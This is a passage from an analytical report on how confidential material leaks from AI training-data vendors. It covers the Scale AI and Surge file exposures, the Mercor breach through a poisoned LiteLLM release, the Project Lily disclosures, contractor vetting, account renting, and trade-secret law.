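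But knowing a profession does not mean knowing how labs train models. A cardiologist might recognise a dangerous omission without realising that the rubric designed to catch it would interest another developer. One person told Barber and Denain that a very heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, could be better than an AI researcher at finding a model's limits. Software engineers are probably the contractors best placed to work out what a lab is doing, since many know the subject, use the models all day and understand how automated tests score their work.

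A lab could test this fairly cheaply by giving experts and lay workers the same guidelines and sample tasks from an old project, asking them where the model was weak, and comparing their guesses with its own test results. I expect a large gap between the two groups in law or chemistry and almost none in video captioning, where anyone can see the mistakes.

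## How has confidential material escaped in the known cases?

Few leaks from AI data work are publicly known, and the main cases all date from June 2025 or later. Two vendors left files open on the web, hackers stole data from a third, and a journalist obtained internal documents about an OpenAI project.

### Open links at Scale AI and Surge

In June 2025, Business Insider found that anyone with the link could open 85 Google Docs about Scale AI's work for Google, Meta and xAI. Some were labeled "confidential." The documents included manuals that set out what Google thought was wrong with Bard, its chatbot at the time, and how contractors should fix it. The xAI documents included a list of about 700 prompts for improving a chatbot's conversation. Other files gave contractors' private email addresses and listed some people as suspected cheats. Scale said it was investigating, and it stopped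 users from sharing documents publicly.

Judging by the subjects, much of this was generalist work, and it probably had little value to a competitor by then. Google had renamed Bard in February 2024, and any developer could commission 700 everyday prompts cheaply. The manuals would have been worth more while Google was still trying to fix the problems they described, and a rival could have read them then if the links were already open. Anyone with a link could open the files without signing in, so Scale may have had no way to find out who had seen them.

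An open link is an easy way to get instructions to thousands of people who join and leave projects at short notice. Giving each person an account and withdrawing it when they leave is safer, but this is much easier with a small, stable team. Expert teams are not always small or stable. A vendor that puts hundreds of professionals on a project and ends it two days later has much the same reason to use an open link.

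Surge AI also left project files open from its work on Anthropic's model Claude. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* quotes a second Business Insider investigation, from July 2025, which found the files on Google Drive. Surge was trying to make the model sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately. One file was a spreadsheet of websites that gig workers should use or avoid, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. Surge reportedly created the spreadsheet, so it may reflect Surge's understanding of what Anthropic wanted rather than Anthropic's own policy. Surge locked the files shortly after Business Insider asked about them.

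The spreadsheet was embarrassing mainly because of copyright. Many of the approved sites restrict the use of their content, and the Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar said they had no agreement with Anthropic to use their data for training. The spreadsheet would have been less useful to a competitor, because nearly every chatbot developer wants its model to sound natural and cite sources accurately. The detailed instructions may have been more useful than those broad aims.

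The magazine Inc. separately found Surge "safety guidelines" that month, on subjects such as medical advice, hate speech and violence. The guidelines were general, and nothing tied them to Anthropic. Futurism reports that Surge last updated them in July 2024, and that its contractors work through a subsidiary called DataAnnotation.Tech. Surge took the guidelines down and told Inc. that they were several years old and purely for internal research. Both dates could be right if Surge revised an older document. If the guidelines were only for internal research, their exposure embarrassed Surge but didn't leak any lab's secrets.

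### How hackers got into Mercor

The theft from Mercor began with LiteLLM, a software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI services. According to The Next Web, a hacking group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and through it obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. The group then used them to publish two malicious versions of the library.

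Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, date the first release to 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026. Both versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but many systems install the newest version of a library automatically, so the malware could still reach many companies. One version ran its malware when a program loaded LiteLLM, and the other ran it whenever Python started. Both collected passwords and access keys for cloud services and databases and sent them to the attackers.

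Stolen keys keep working until somebody changes them, so the danger didn't end when the poisoned versions disappeared. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) gives the period of unauthorised access as 24 to 30 March and confirms that the intruder downloaded data. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, but Kannegieter reports that Lapsus$, an extortion gang, announced on 30 March that it had the data. The intruder may therefore have kept some access until the theft was already public.

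It isn't clear how Lapsus$ got the data. Some security researchers think TeamPCP had recently started working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

Most of the figures for the size of the theft come from Lapsus$, which was trying to sell the data and so had a reason to exaggerate. The table separates Mercor's account from everyone else's.

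| | Mercor's account | Claims by others |
|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | The intruder downloaded data, of unstated size | About 4 terabytes (attackers) |
| People affected | "A very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | More than 40,000 (plaintiffs) |
| Personal data | Some sensitive information | Recorded interviews, identity documents and Social Security numbers (attackers and plaintiffs) |
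| Mercor's own files | No details | 939 gigabytes of source code (attackers) |
| Labs' material | "Very limited" impact | Customers' datasets and details of secret projects (unconfirmed online reports) |

Reports differ on how much data the attackers claimed to have stolen. According to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*, Lapsus$ claimed "hundreds of gigabytes". SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), a service that tracks attacks, puts the gang's claim at about four terabytes. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page about the case by the law firm Hausfeld, repeats the breakdown of the larger figure, but the complaint it describes takes those numbers from public reporting, so the lawsuits don't independently confirm them.

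The two counts of people could both be right. Forty thousand is 0.8% of five million, a share that Mercor might reasonably call very limited. But Mercor hired only 30,000 contractors in 2025, so a list of 40,000 could include a large share of the people who had worked there.

According to the attackers' breakdown, about three terabytes consisted of interview recordings and identity documents, and another 211 gigabytes was a user database, together more than three-quarters of the total. Mercor would have this kind of material because it recruits people by name and interviews them on video. These checks help a vendor identify dishonest contractors, but they also create files that a thief can use against honest ones. A platform that checked its workers less closely would have fewer such records to lose.

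### What did the labs lose?

Mercor (2026) announced on 25 June that it had completed its investigation with help from Google's security firm Mandiant and others. It said the impact on customers' information was "very limited" because many customers have contractors work on the customers' own platforms. This is plausible, since an intruder at Mercor won't necessarily find a copy of a rubric that an expert typed straight into a lab's software.

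But "many" customers isn't all of them, and Mercor handles some of this material itself when it tests new tasks on a customer's model. Project information can also end up outside the platform where people do the work. Nolan reports that the samples Lapsus$ posted appeared to include Slack messages and internal support tickets, which, if genuine, could include contractors' discussions of a client's project.

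Screenshots are another possible source of leaks. Bindley (2026), in *USA*, reports an allegation that the breach exposed images of workers' computer screens. Mercor's critics also object to these images on privacy grounds. A screenshot taken during a task would show at least part of the task, even if the task was on a lab's platform. Mercor calls the claims in the lawsuits speculative and says it will contest them.

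Mercor gave each customer findings about its own data, and those findings remain private. In the weeks after the breach, Kannegieter wrote that it was unclear how much annotated data or information about labs' methods had got out, as opposed to details about the experts, and outsiders still can't tell. It seems likely that some information about labs' projects escaped, because an intruder had up to six days inside Mercor, which works for several labs. But there is no good public evidence that anyone took large sets of finished tasks and rubrics.

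The labs' reactions are a little more informative, since the labs know things the public doesn't. Meta first paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and later ended it, citing a security review after the incident, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, as TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reported in April. Anthropic declined to comment.

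Mercor also wrote in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's pause, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. If the other labs did buy more after reading their findings, they probably didn't think they had lost anything disastrous, but they may have needed the data badly enough to accept a serious loss. Meta may have paused because it doubted Mercor's security in general, whatever the thieves took.

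The asking price, which Kannegieter gives as an alleged $1 million for nonexclusive use, is weaker evidence. It is low enough that there might have been little lab material for sale, but stolen data should sell at a large discount anyway. A buyer can't easily check it first, could face prosecution for using it, and knows that the seller may offer the same files to competitors. An extortion gang may also not have known what a good set of legal rubrics was worth. It isn't publicly known whether anyone paid.

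Mercor faced consequences from contractors as well as customers. Lisa Gill filed a class action on 1 April, two days after the announcement by Lapsus$. By 22 April the company faced at least seven such suits, according to Bindley. Mercor offered the people it notified two years of credit monitoring and said it had no evidence that their data had been used fraudulently. It also said it now changes its access keys regularly, audits the outside software it depends on and has staff watching for intrusions around the clock.

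Auditing outside software is useful, but the same kind of attack can happen again. On 21 October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM's release process a second time and published another version that stole credentials. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Contained* that they had removed the release and believed they had identified how the attackers got in. They named no data vendor as a victim.

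### The documents from Project Lily

In September 2026 a journalist obtained material from an OpenAI project, apparently with help from somebody who had access. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. He had seen instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and users' prompts. One of the people he interviewed worked with the prompts, and Cox didn't quote any of them, to protect his sources.

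Each contractor reads a prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises several replies. The documents show OpenAI trying to make ChatGPT less flattering and less likely to present itself as human. Contractors don't see usernames, but some prompts come with a summary of the user's earlier requests, which may include roughly where the person lives. OpenAI uses software to remove personal details from the conversations, but acknowledges that the software can miss some.

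The job is more like the rating work of 2023 than like building a simulated law firm. But these contractors see whole conversations and share Slack channels, so they can reveal much more than most annotators could then. A lab's confidential material can also include its users' secrets, which don't lose their value when a better model comes out.

The person who spoke to Cox thought ChatGPT users had no idea that contractors were reading their chats. If the source acted out of concern for those users, they aren't much like a contractor who sells rubrics to a competitor. Giving documents to a journalist brings no obvious profit, and someone willing to do it might never consider helping a rival lab. This report counts both acts as leaks, but evidence about one is a poor guide to how common the other is.

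Expert contractors also talk to journalists, though they usually reveal less. Much of Dzieza's 2026 reporting on projects at Mercor relied on people who had worked there. They described their tasks, their pay and the sudden end of their projects, despite rules against discussing the work. These interviews revealed some confidential information about how projects run, but a rival would need the tasks themselves to train a model.

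### Most of it came from vendors' systems

| Route | Case | Workers on the project | Material | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Scale AI, June 2025 | Contractors, apparently many of them generalists | 85 documents on work for Google, Meta and xAI | Scale stopped public sharing |
| Carelessness | Surge AI, July 2025 | Gig workers | Files on work for Anthropic and, separately, general safety guidelines | Surge locked or removed the files |
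| Theft | Mercor, March 2026 | People hired as experts, with some generalists | Contractors' personal data and an unknown amount of lab material | Meta left, contractors sued |
| Deliberate disclosure | Project Lily, September 2026 | Contractors who rate replies | OpenAI's guides, Slack channels and users' prompts | Publicity for a practice that few users knew about |

The largest exposures came from vendors' systems, and none of them required a contractor to break confidentiality. Hiring more trustworthy doctors or lawyers would not have changed the settings on Scale's documents or stopped the poisoned copy of LiteLLM. A lab that wants to prevent another loss as large as Mercor's should look at how its vendors store files and how many customers' files they keep together.

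These cases are very weak evidence about whether experts leak more than crowdworkers. There are too few of them, and nobody outside the vendors knows how many people of each kind had access to the files. Expert work has also grown quickly since 2023, so an increase in incidents at firms that hire experts could be due to the greater volume of work. Mercor's breach isn't evidence that its contractors leak, since the intruder got in through software.

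### Leaks that nobody would hear about

The known cases are also strongly biased toward leaks that someone gained from making public. Journalists found the files at Scale and Surge and wrote about them. Lapsus$ advertised its theft because it wanted money. Cox's source gave him material for an article.

When a contractor describes a corporate law rubric to an engineer at a rival lab, both want the leak to stay secret. The lab that paid for the rubric still has it, so nothing appears to be missing. It may later notice that the rival's model has improved at corporate law, but this is weak evidence of a leak, because rivals' models improve all the time and the rival could have hired its own lawyers.

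xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information from former xAI employees. It knew who the employees were and where they had gone to work. A judge still dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The ruling shows how hard it is to link a departing worker's knowledge to a competitor's actions, but it doesn't prove that no information changed hands.

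Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that Scale AI sued Mercor over more than 100 documents that a former executive allegedly downloaded. Downloads can leave a trail, but an expert who remembers the main points of a rubric can pass them on without downloading anything.

No public study measures what share of such disclosures ever comes to light. A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that the share is 2% and that each disclosure has the same independent chance of discovery. Then:

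chance of hearing about none of *n* disclosures = 0.98ⁿ

If 2% of disclosures such as a contractor selling rubrics to a rival became public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 55% if there had been 30, and about 13% if there had been 100. So if the public has heard of no such sale, there may have been none, but 30 could also plausibly have gone unnoticed. The 2% is only an illustration. If half of all such disclosures came to light, the chance of hearing about none of 30 would be around one in a billion, and the lack of known cases would be very reassuring.

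Some thefts from vendors probably stay hidden too. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack, but according to SANS Internet Storm Center, it was the first to officially acknowledge a breach by TeamPCP's campaign. Kannegieter speculates that more sophisticated hackers may also be after Mercor's data. A government or rival developer that stole the files would have no reason to auction them. So even if contractors have made a number of hidden disclosures, these may not outnumber the hidden thefts.

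Secret sales could be rare even if most go undiscovered. A contractor would have to realise that the material was valuable, keep a usable copy or memory of it, and find someone at another lab willing to take the legal risk. Many contractors don't know which lab they work for, let alone who might buy its rubrics. Those who already know someone at a competitor could skip the hardest step, finding a buyer, but the public cases don't show how many contractors have such contacts.

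## Do credential and identity checks keep out people who would leak?

Secret sales are hard to discover afterwards, so it would help a lot if vendors could avoid hiring people who would make them. Experts seem much easier to screen than crowdworkers. In the United States, anyone can check with state bars and medical boards whether a lawyer or doctor has a licence, and often whether they have been disciplined. Vendors could also look up a scientist's publications or talk to a banker's former colleagues. A professional record takes years to build, whereas a crowdworker who loses an account for cheating may be able to open another the same day.

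But the register shows only that a lawyer of that name exists. The vendor still has to find out whether the applicant is that lawyer, whether they are good at the work, and whether they will keep the client's secrets. Most vendor checks address only the first two questions.

### What the steps test

Mercor's process is the best documented. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, an applicant creates a profile and then has a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which reviews their résumé, asks about their skills and follows up on the answers. Applicants can retake the interview up to three times, and some roles add a written exercise. Mercor checks identity and background only after selecting someone for a project, but before they can log any hours.

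| Step | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | Claimed experience | Whether the claims are true |
| AI video interview | Whether the person on camera knows the field | Whether someone is helping off camera |
| Written exercise | Ability to do the job | Who, or which chatbot, wrote it |
| Identity document | Whether the document is real and belongs to the applicant | Who will use the account later |
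| Background check | Past trouble that left a record | First offences and future ones |

Applicants also sign a confidentiality agreement and give tax and payment details. The agreement may discourage some of them from leaking, but it doesn't test anything about them.

The interview and the exercise don't help in judging honesty, because a dishonest cardiologist can pass both as easily as an honest one. Only the background check bears directly on trust, and it is limited. Such checks mostly look for criminal convictions and sometimes confirm jobs and degrees. There is no register of people who have broken a confidentiality agreement. Criminal records also vary considerably between countries, and Mercor's contractors come from more than 45.

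A passed assessment carries over to other suitable roles at Mercor, so a doctor doesn't have to prove their medical knowledge again for each project. Reusing old results is sensible for competence, which changes slowly, but not for trustworthiness, since a person's finances or loyalties can change in a month.

### The experts at Bulba

Checks also fail when nobody carries them out. Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme, which trained Google's AI systems, required specialists in the relevant fields. According to internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. and summarised in Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and chatbot-written reasoning during 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, and many of them still got paid.

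A former Remotasks manager told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees but that nobody verified the degrees or ran background checks. The manager also said that the staff who assigned workers once sent 800 spammers to one team. Some of the people Scale removed came back by using a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from.

Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos, it told staff to reject or remove contributors from several countries, including Kenya, Egypt, Pakistan and Venezuela. This excludes honest experts, such as chemists in Kenya, and people can get around it by hiding their location with a VPN. Scale also advised supervisors to run submissions through a tool that tries to detect chatbot text.

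Scale said that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. That may well be true, but it only addresses the complaint about quality, because spammers had access to the project, and probably to Google's instructions, before Scale deleted their work.

No one has reported that these spammers passed Google's material to anyone. They seem to have wanted easy money, and selling documents to a competitor is harder. The episode matters for leaks mainly because Scale didn't reliably know who was on an "expert" project or how to keep someone off it. If a spammer had leaked documents, Scale might have had only a false name and location to trace them with.

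### Accounts for rent

A vendor can inspect an applicant's documents carefully and still not know who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for training language models. Outlier pays according to the worker's country, so an account in Spain or Canada is worth much more than one in Kenya or India. People in low-paid countries therefore look for Europeans or North Americans who will lend their identities for a share of the earnings.

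The reporters first posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome. A man with a Kenyan phone number, who called himself Felix, asked for Bartolome's details to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. Because Outlier looks for ordinary VPNs, Felix used a residential proxy, which routed his traffic through somebody's home connection in Spain. Outlier sent a confirmation text to the Spanish phone and then asked for photo identification, and the reporters stopped there.

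If they had gone on, Bartolome could have uploaded his own genuine document, and there would have been no forgery to detect. DeleteMe, a privacy company, reports that Outlier's identity check also collects selfies and possibly biometric data such as face or voice recordings, and that these are kept for up to two years. This helps against someone using a stolen passport, but much less when the passport's owner is willing to supply the selfie too. Vendors also have to store this material, and the hackers who broke into Mercor claimed to have taken files of this kind.

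Buying a ready-made account went worse for the reporters. A seller called Rehan wanted $70 for one that supposedly paid $35 an hour, then another $30 for an add-on, then $50 more. They paid the first $100 and got nothing. Many of the accounts on sale may not exist.

The size of the market for AI training accounts is hard to judge. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to both real and fake accounts, according to extracts in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, so the count is a poor guide to how many impostors are working on projects. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters got in touch. Fortune (2025) reported that Facebook groups also sold access to Uber and DoorDash driver accounts, including one group with "For Rent And Sell" in its name.

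The workers are better evidence that some of the trade in accounts is real. The reporters advertised for a worker, offering 40% of an account's earnings, and talked to six Kenyans. One showed them a Canadian account he had used the week before and said its owner let him keep half. Another, a mathematician in Nairobi, sent pictures of his work on an Italian account. The pictures included dates and project names, which he was showing to a stranger to get a job.

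Renting out an account is itself a leak, because an unauthorised person sees the lab's instructions. Most such leaks probably do the lab no harm, since the worker wants to keep earning and has good reason to avoid attention. The more serious problem is that leaks become harder to trace, because an investigation would lead to the account's owner in Italy, who may never have read the task.

Outlier catches some of this. A Kenyan who said he managed a team of workers complained that it had blocked 40 of his accounts, apparently in maths, physics and chemistry. He didn't know how Outlier had detected them, but he was sure it wasn't through the proxies. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany had also noticed many more bans. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it watches for suspicious behaviour. It didn't directly answer whether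 it can be certain that the registered person does the work.

A rented account is more tempting in a high-paid field than in video captioning, because half of a lawyer's hourly rate is a lot of money. But the stand-in has to produce work that passes expert review, which fewer people can do, even with a chatbot's help. Renting out accounts is probably rarer among practising lawyers and doctors than among generalists, though nobody has published figures.

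### What spies show about vetting

Even if a vendor fixed all these problems and every contractor were the qualified person they claimed to be, the vendor would still need to know whether these people are less likely to leak.

The US government puts far more effort into screening people than any data vendor does. Before it grants a security clearance, it investigates a person's background and makes a formal decision on the results. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015*, studied 209 people who committed espionage-related offences, for PERSEREC, a defence research centre. Of these, 186 committed "classic" espionage, which means passing secrets to a foreign government or trying to. When they began, 134 of the 186 (72%) held a clearance. Another 10 used access they had once had, and 20 relied on an accomplice's access.

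The 72% shows that a determined minority gets through vetting, or turns bad afterwards, even when the checks are much more thorough than a data vendor's. It doesn't show how many would-be spies vetting keeps out, because Herbig's data cover known offenders and there is no matching count of the applicants whom vetting stopped or put off. A clearance is the normal way to get at secrets, so most spies would hold one even if vetting had turned away nine out of ten people who wanted to spy.

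Herbig's tables record when people started spying, not when they first thought of it, but many probably formed the intention after they had passed the check. In the six months before the offence, 68 of the 209 reportedly had trouble with debt, 20 had marital problems and 19 were going through a separation or divorce. For 16 people, a conflict at work or with someone close to them seems to have been the trigger. These are undercounts, because Herbig worked mostly from press and court accounts. Hindsight may also bias them, since reporters look for debts once they know that somebody is a spy.

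Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, says that some recruits hide a plan to spy, but "more commonly" the circumstances that lead to spying come later. *Psychology of Espionage*, an article on the CIA's website, lists three conditions for becoming a spy: personality problems, a state of crisis and an easy opportunity. A check at hiring might pick up some personality problems, but it can't detect a crisis that hasn't happened yet. The opportunity depends on how much the employer lets people see.

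Vetting also has a mixed record with people who planned to spy from the start. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver $70,000 while he applied for jobs at the State Department and the CIA. He failed the State Department's exam twice, and the authorities arrested him in 2010 for lying on his CIA application, before he had seen any secrets. Kendall Myers, by contrast, got Secret and later Top Secret clearances after Cuban intelligence had recruited him and told him to look for a job with access. He got them even though he had killed a teenage girl in a car accident, and he and his wife had grown marijuana in their basement and taken illegal trips to Cuba. The couple spied for Cuba for three decades. A data vendor's video interview would be unlikely to stop a well-qualified applicant with a hidden loyalty like Myers's.

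One of Herbig's cases closely resembles what happened at Bulba. In 1985 Randy Jeffries was a messenger for a Washington company that transcribed secret testimony for Congressional committees and federal agencies. The company had lied to government auditors about its security. Jeffries had no clearance, had recently been in drug rehabilitation, and was two months into the job when he took home classified pages he was meant to destroy. He gave more than 40 of them to the Soviets. The government had strict rules about who could see its secrets, just as Google wanted people with degrees, but both relied on a contractor to apply those requirements.

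Spies are an imperfect guide to contractors. A government career can last 30 years, long enough for debts and grievances to build up, while a data project may last a few weeks. Any motive a contractor has for leaking may therefore be more likely to predate the job. But a vendor could hardly reject everyone with money worries, because its workforce includes people who have lost their jobs and graduates who can't find one. Moreover, money was a motive for only 28% of Herbig's offenders since 1990, and 68% received no payment.

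Education doesn't seem to protect against spying either. Of the 40 offenders since 1990 whose schooling Herbig knew, 14 had postgraduate degrees.

### OpenAI's three employees

A recent case at OpenAI involved people whom the company knew much better than it knows most contractors. On 1 October 2026 it announced that it had parted with three staff members who had mishandled sensitive information. Constantin's *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (2026) reports that two were safety researchers and one was a research programme manager. They allegedly gave an outside group that tests AI models details about the company, including some about how it builds its systems. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). These allegations come from an employer and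 an unnamed source, and OpenAI hasn't identified the group.

Even if the allegations are entirely true, it is hard to think of a check at hiring that would have helped. The employees' identity and competence weren't in doubt, and the only visible hint was their opinions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that the three people the Wall Street Journal identified had all posted regularly about AI safety. One of them put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 10%. A company that refused to employ people with such worries would struggle to staff a safety team and would mostly turn away people who would never leak anything.

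OpenAI also officially shares information with outside testers, and says it will let them test its most capable models sooner. Its complaint was that the three had acted outside its procedures. Whether someone will bypass a procedure they consider too slow or restrictive depends as much on the situation as on the person. Like the disclosures about Project Lily, the case is poor evidence about theft for profit.

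### Who is left after vetting?

The table gives a rough judgement of how well hiring checks would work against different people, assuming the vendor carries them out.

| Person | Would the checks stop them? |
|---|---|
| Applicant with an invented degree or licence | Usually, if the vendor asks whoever issued it |
| Banned worker returning under a new name | Usually, if the vendor compares documents and faces |
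| Trader who runs dozens of accounts | Often, though each account may have a real owner |
| Worker on one account, rented from a willing owner | Seldom |
| Qualified applicant who already plans to sell material | Seldom |
| Contractor who later needs money or feels cheated | No |
| Contractor who thinks outsiders ought to know | No |
| Careless contractor | No |

Anonymous platforms have the most trouble keeping out the people in the top rows, so using experts has a real advantage there. But the people in those rows aren't necessarily the most likely to leak something valuable. Someone with a false chemistry degree mainly wants to be paid, and may not understand the rubrics well enough to know which ones a rival would want. The lower rows can include the best-qualified experts on the project.

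Stricter screening for trustworthiness would work poorly if few contractors leak and most of those decide to only after they are hired. As an invented example, suppose that a vendor has 30,000 contractors and that 100 of them would leak on purpose, 30 of whom already plan to when they apply. Suppose also that a check flags 80% of those 30 and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which is surely better than any existing check can do. It would stop 24 of the planners and, by chance, three or four of the people who would have decided to leak later, leaving more than 70 of the 100. It would also reject about 1,500 people who would never have leaked. The checks vendors actually have would miss more leakers, reject more honest experts, or both.

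## Do a known name, good pay and a contract deter leaks?

Fear of the consequences might deter someone who thinks about leaking months after being hired, when checks at hiring can no longer help. Experts seem to have more to fear than crowdworkers. A radiologist or tax lawyer has a reputation that took years to build, may own a house, and can earn several times a crowdworker's rate on the next project. The vendor also has their name and a confidentiality agreement they signed, so it knows whom to sue.

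None of this deters a leak unless the expert thinks there is a fair chance of getting caught. Someone who coldly considered selling a file would compare the price with:

expected loss = chance of discovery × chance of tracing × chance of punishment × cost of punishment

A severe penalty does little to deter leaks if the chance of discovery is very small. In an invented example, punishment would cost a lawyer $500,000 in lost earnings and legal fees. If labs discover 2% of secret sales, trace a tenth of those to the right person and punish half of the people they identify, the lawyer's expected loss from a sale is only $500. If labs discovered half of all sales, with the other rates unchanged, it would be $12,500.

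Few people make this calculation, and some contractors are clearly afraid, like those who made up extra code names for their projects. But fear does little to stop people who don't think of what they are doing as a leak. Tangermann's *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* reports that, according to a Mercor spokeswoman, the company had caught contractors using AI to rate AI models' outputs, even though they have to install time-tracking software. If they pasted the outputs into another company's chatbot, they leaked them, probably just to save time.

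### One name among hundreds

A leak is easier to trace when fewer people can open the file. A rubric is open to its author, a few reviewers and some vendor staff, so an exact copy at a rival lab would point to a short list of suspects. Guidelines may go to hundreds of people, and even if access logs showed that only 40 of them had opened the leaked version, the vendor would have no good reason to accuse any one of them. Giving each person a slightly different copy would help the vendor trace a copied file, but not a leak by someone who retold the contents from memory.

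An expert on a large project may therefore be almost as hard to identify as a crowdworker. Hundreds of contractors worked on Project Lily, which may be one reason somebody felt safe enough to help 404 Media.

### What would a professional lose?

A professional licence gives a lab only limited protection against leaks. Lawyers owe confidentiality to their clients and doctors to their patients, and a lab that buys rubrics is normally neither. Licensing bodies can still punish serious dishonesty outside professional practice. The American Bar Association's model rules treat fraud and deceit as misconduct wherever they occur, and a doctor can lose their licence over a criminal conviction. A lawyer who sold stolen files might face discipline, but one who talked too freely about a project over dinner almost certainly wouldn't. Most software engineers, consultants and journalists have no professional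 licence.

A leak damages the leaker's reputation only if other people hear about it. A vendor that catches a leaker may end the contract without telling anyone, because the news might drive away customers.

Pay deters leaks only if losing the work would leave the contractor worse off. An average Mercor contractor works about 83 hours a quarter, judging by the total Foody reported, and earns roughly $7,200. Foody has said that rivals such as Scale and Surge pay about $30 an hour, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. On those figures, an average contractor who moved to a rival would lose about $4,700 a quarter. A lawyer with plenty of other work might lose almost nothing, while someone who can't find another job could lose most of their income. Many contractors may be closer to the second case. An extract on beSpacific reports that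 in August 2025 postings on Handshake's job site were down more than 16% from a year earlier, while applications per listing were up 26%.

This is probably enough to discourage people from selling their own tasks. An expert might write eight tasks in 83 hours. A lab would pay perhaps $2,000 for each, but a thief would have to sell them at a large discount. A shared folder is more tempting, because it can hold many more tasks. A contractor who stole a set as large as the one in Mercor's GLM 4.7 experiment, and sold it for a hundredth of its $3.6 million price, would make $36,000, as much as the average contractor earns in 15 months.

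### What can a lab or vendor do to a contractor?

The quickest way for a vendor to punish a leak is to close the contractor's account and offer them no more work. It can do this the same day without going to court, and it can do it to a crowdworker just as easily.

It can also sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement, which may cover material that doesn't qualify as a trade secret. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) advises AI companies to define clearly in employee agreements what is confidential and which duties continue after the job ends. The same advice makes sense for contractors. But if a contractor signs only with the vendor, the lab may have to rely on the vendor to enforce the agreement.

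The other main claim is under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law from 2016. The Act protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A court can order a leaker to stop using or sharing the information and to pay for the loss, and can add up to twice that amount if the leak was wilful and malicious. Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime. The Act gives immunity to people who report a suspected offence in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but the immunity doesn't cover giving documents to a journalist.

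The need to take reasonable measures to keep information secret could weaken a careless vendor's case. If Scale had sued a contractor for passing on one of the documents it left open in 2025, the contractor could have replied that anyone with the link could read it.

Companies sometimes sue individuals as well as competitors. When Scale AI sued Mercor in September 2025, it also named a former Scale executive as a defendant, Axios reported. The documents he allegedly took included strategies for dealing with a large customer, which few contractors would see. A lab that sued a contractor over a few rubrics would rarely recover its legal costs, because a case can easily cost more than the contractor owns, but it might still sue to deter others.

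### Suing the company that benefits

A rival lab has far more money than a contractor, but xAI's failed case against OpenAI shows how much a plaintiff has to prove. xAI sued in September 2025, alleging that employees had taken source code and other secrets when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. When xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence, she refused because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

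By June the case had narrowed to one presentation, which Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said the presentation revealed techniques used to train Grok 4, and pointed to a slide marked "confidential" as evidence that OpenAI knew.

The trade-secret litigator Sarah Tishler explains the weakness of this argument in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. OpenAI's engineers would have had to notice the label and take it to mean that the material belonged to xAI, but they could have thought it referred to Li's promise to keep the recruitment private. They would also have had to realise that the material was a trade secret, not just sensitive. Each step had an innocent explanation, and xAI offered no facts to rule these out.

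Judge Lin also held that a company can be liable only if it actively acquired, disclosed or used a secret, not if it passively received one. She wrote that a different rule could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work" (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). On 15 June she dismissed the case for good.

A month later, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees, which it called a conservative part of the total. Courts can order this when a plaintiff brings a trade secret claim in bad faith. The sum gives an idea of how much litigation costs, even though this case ended before the two sides had to exchange evidence.

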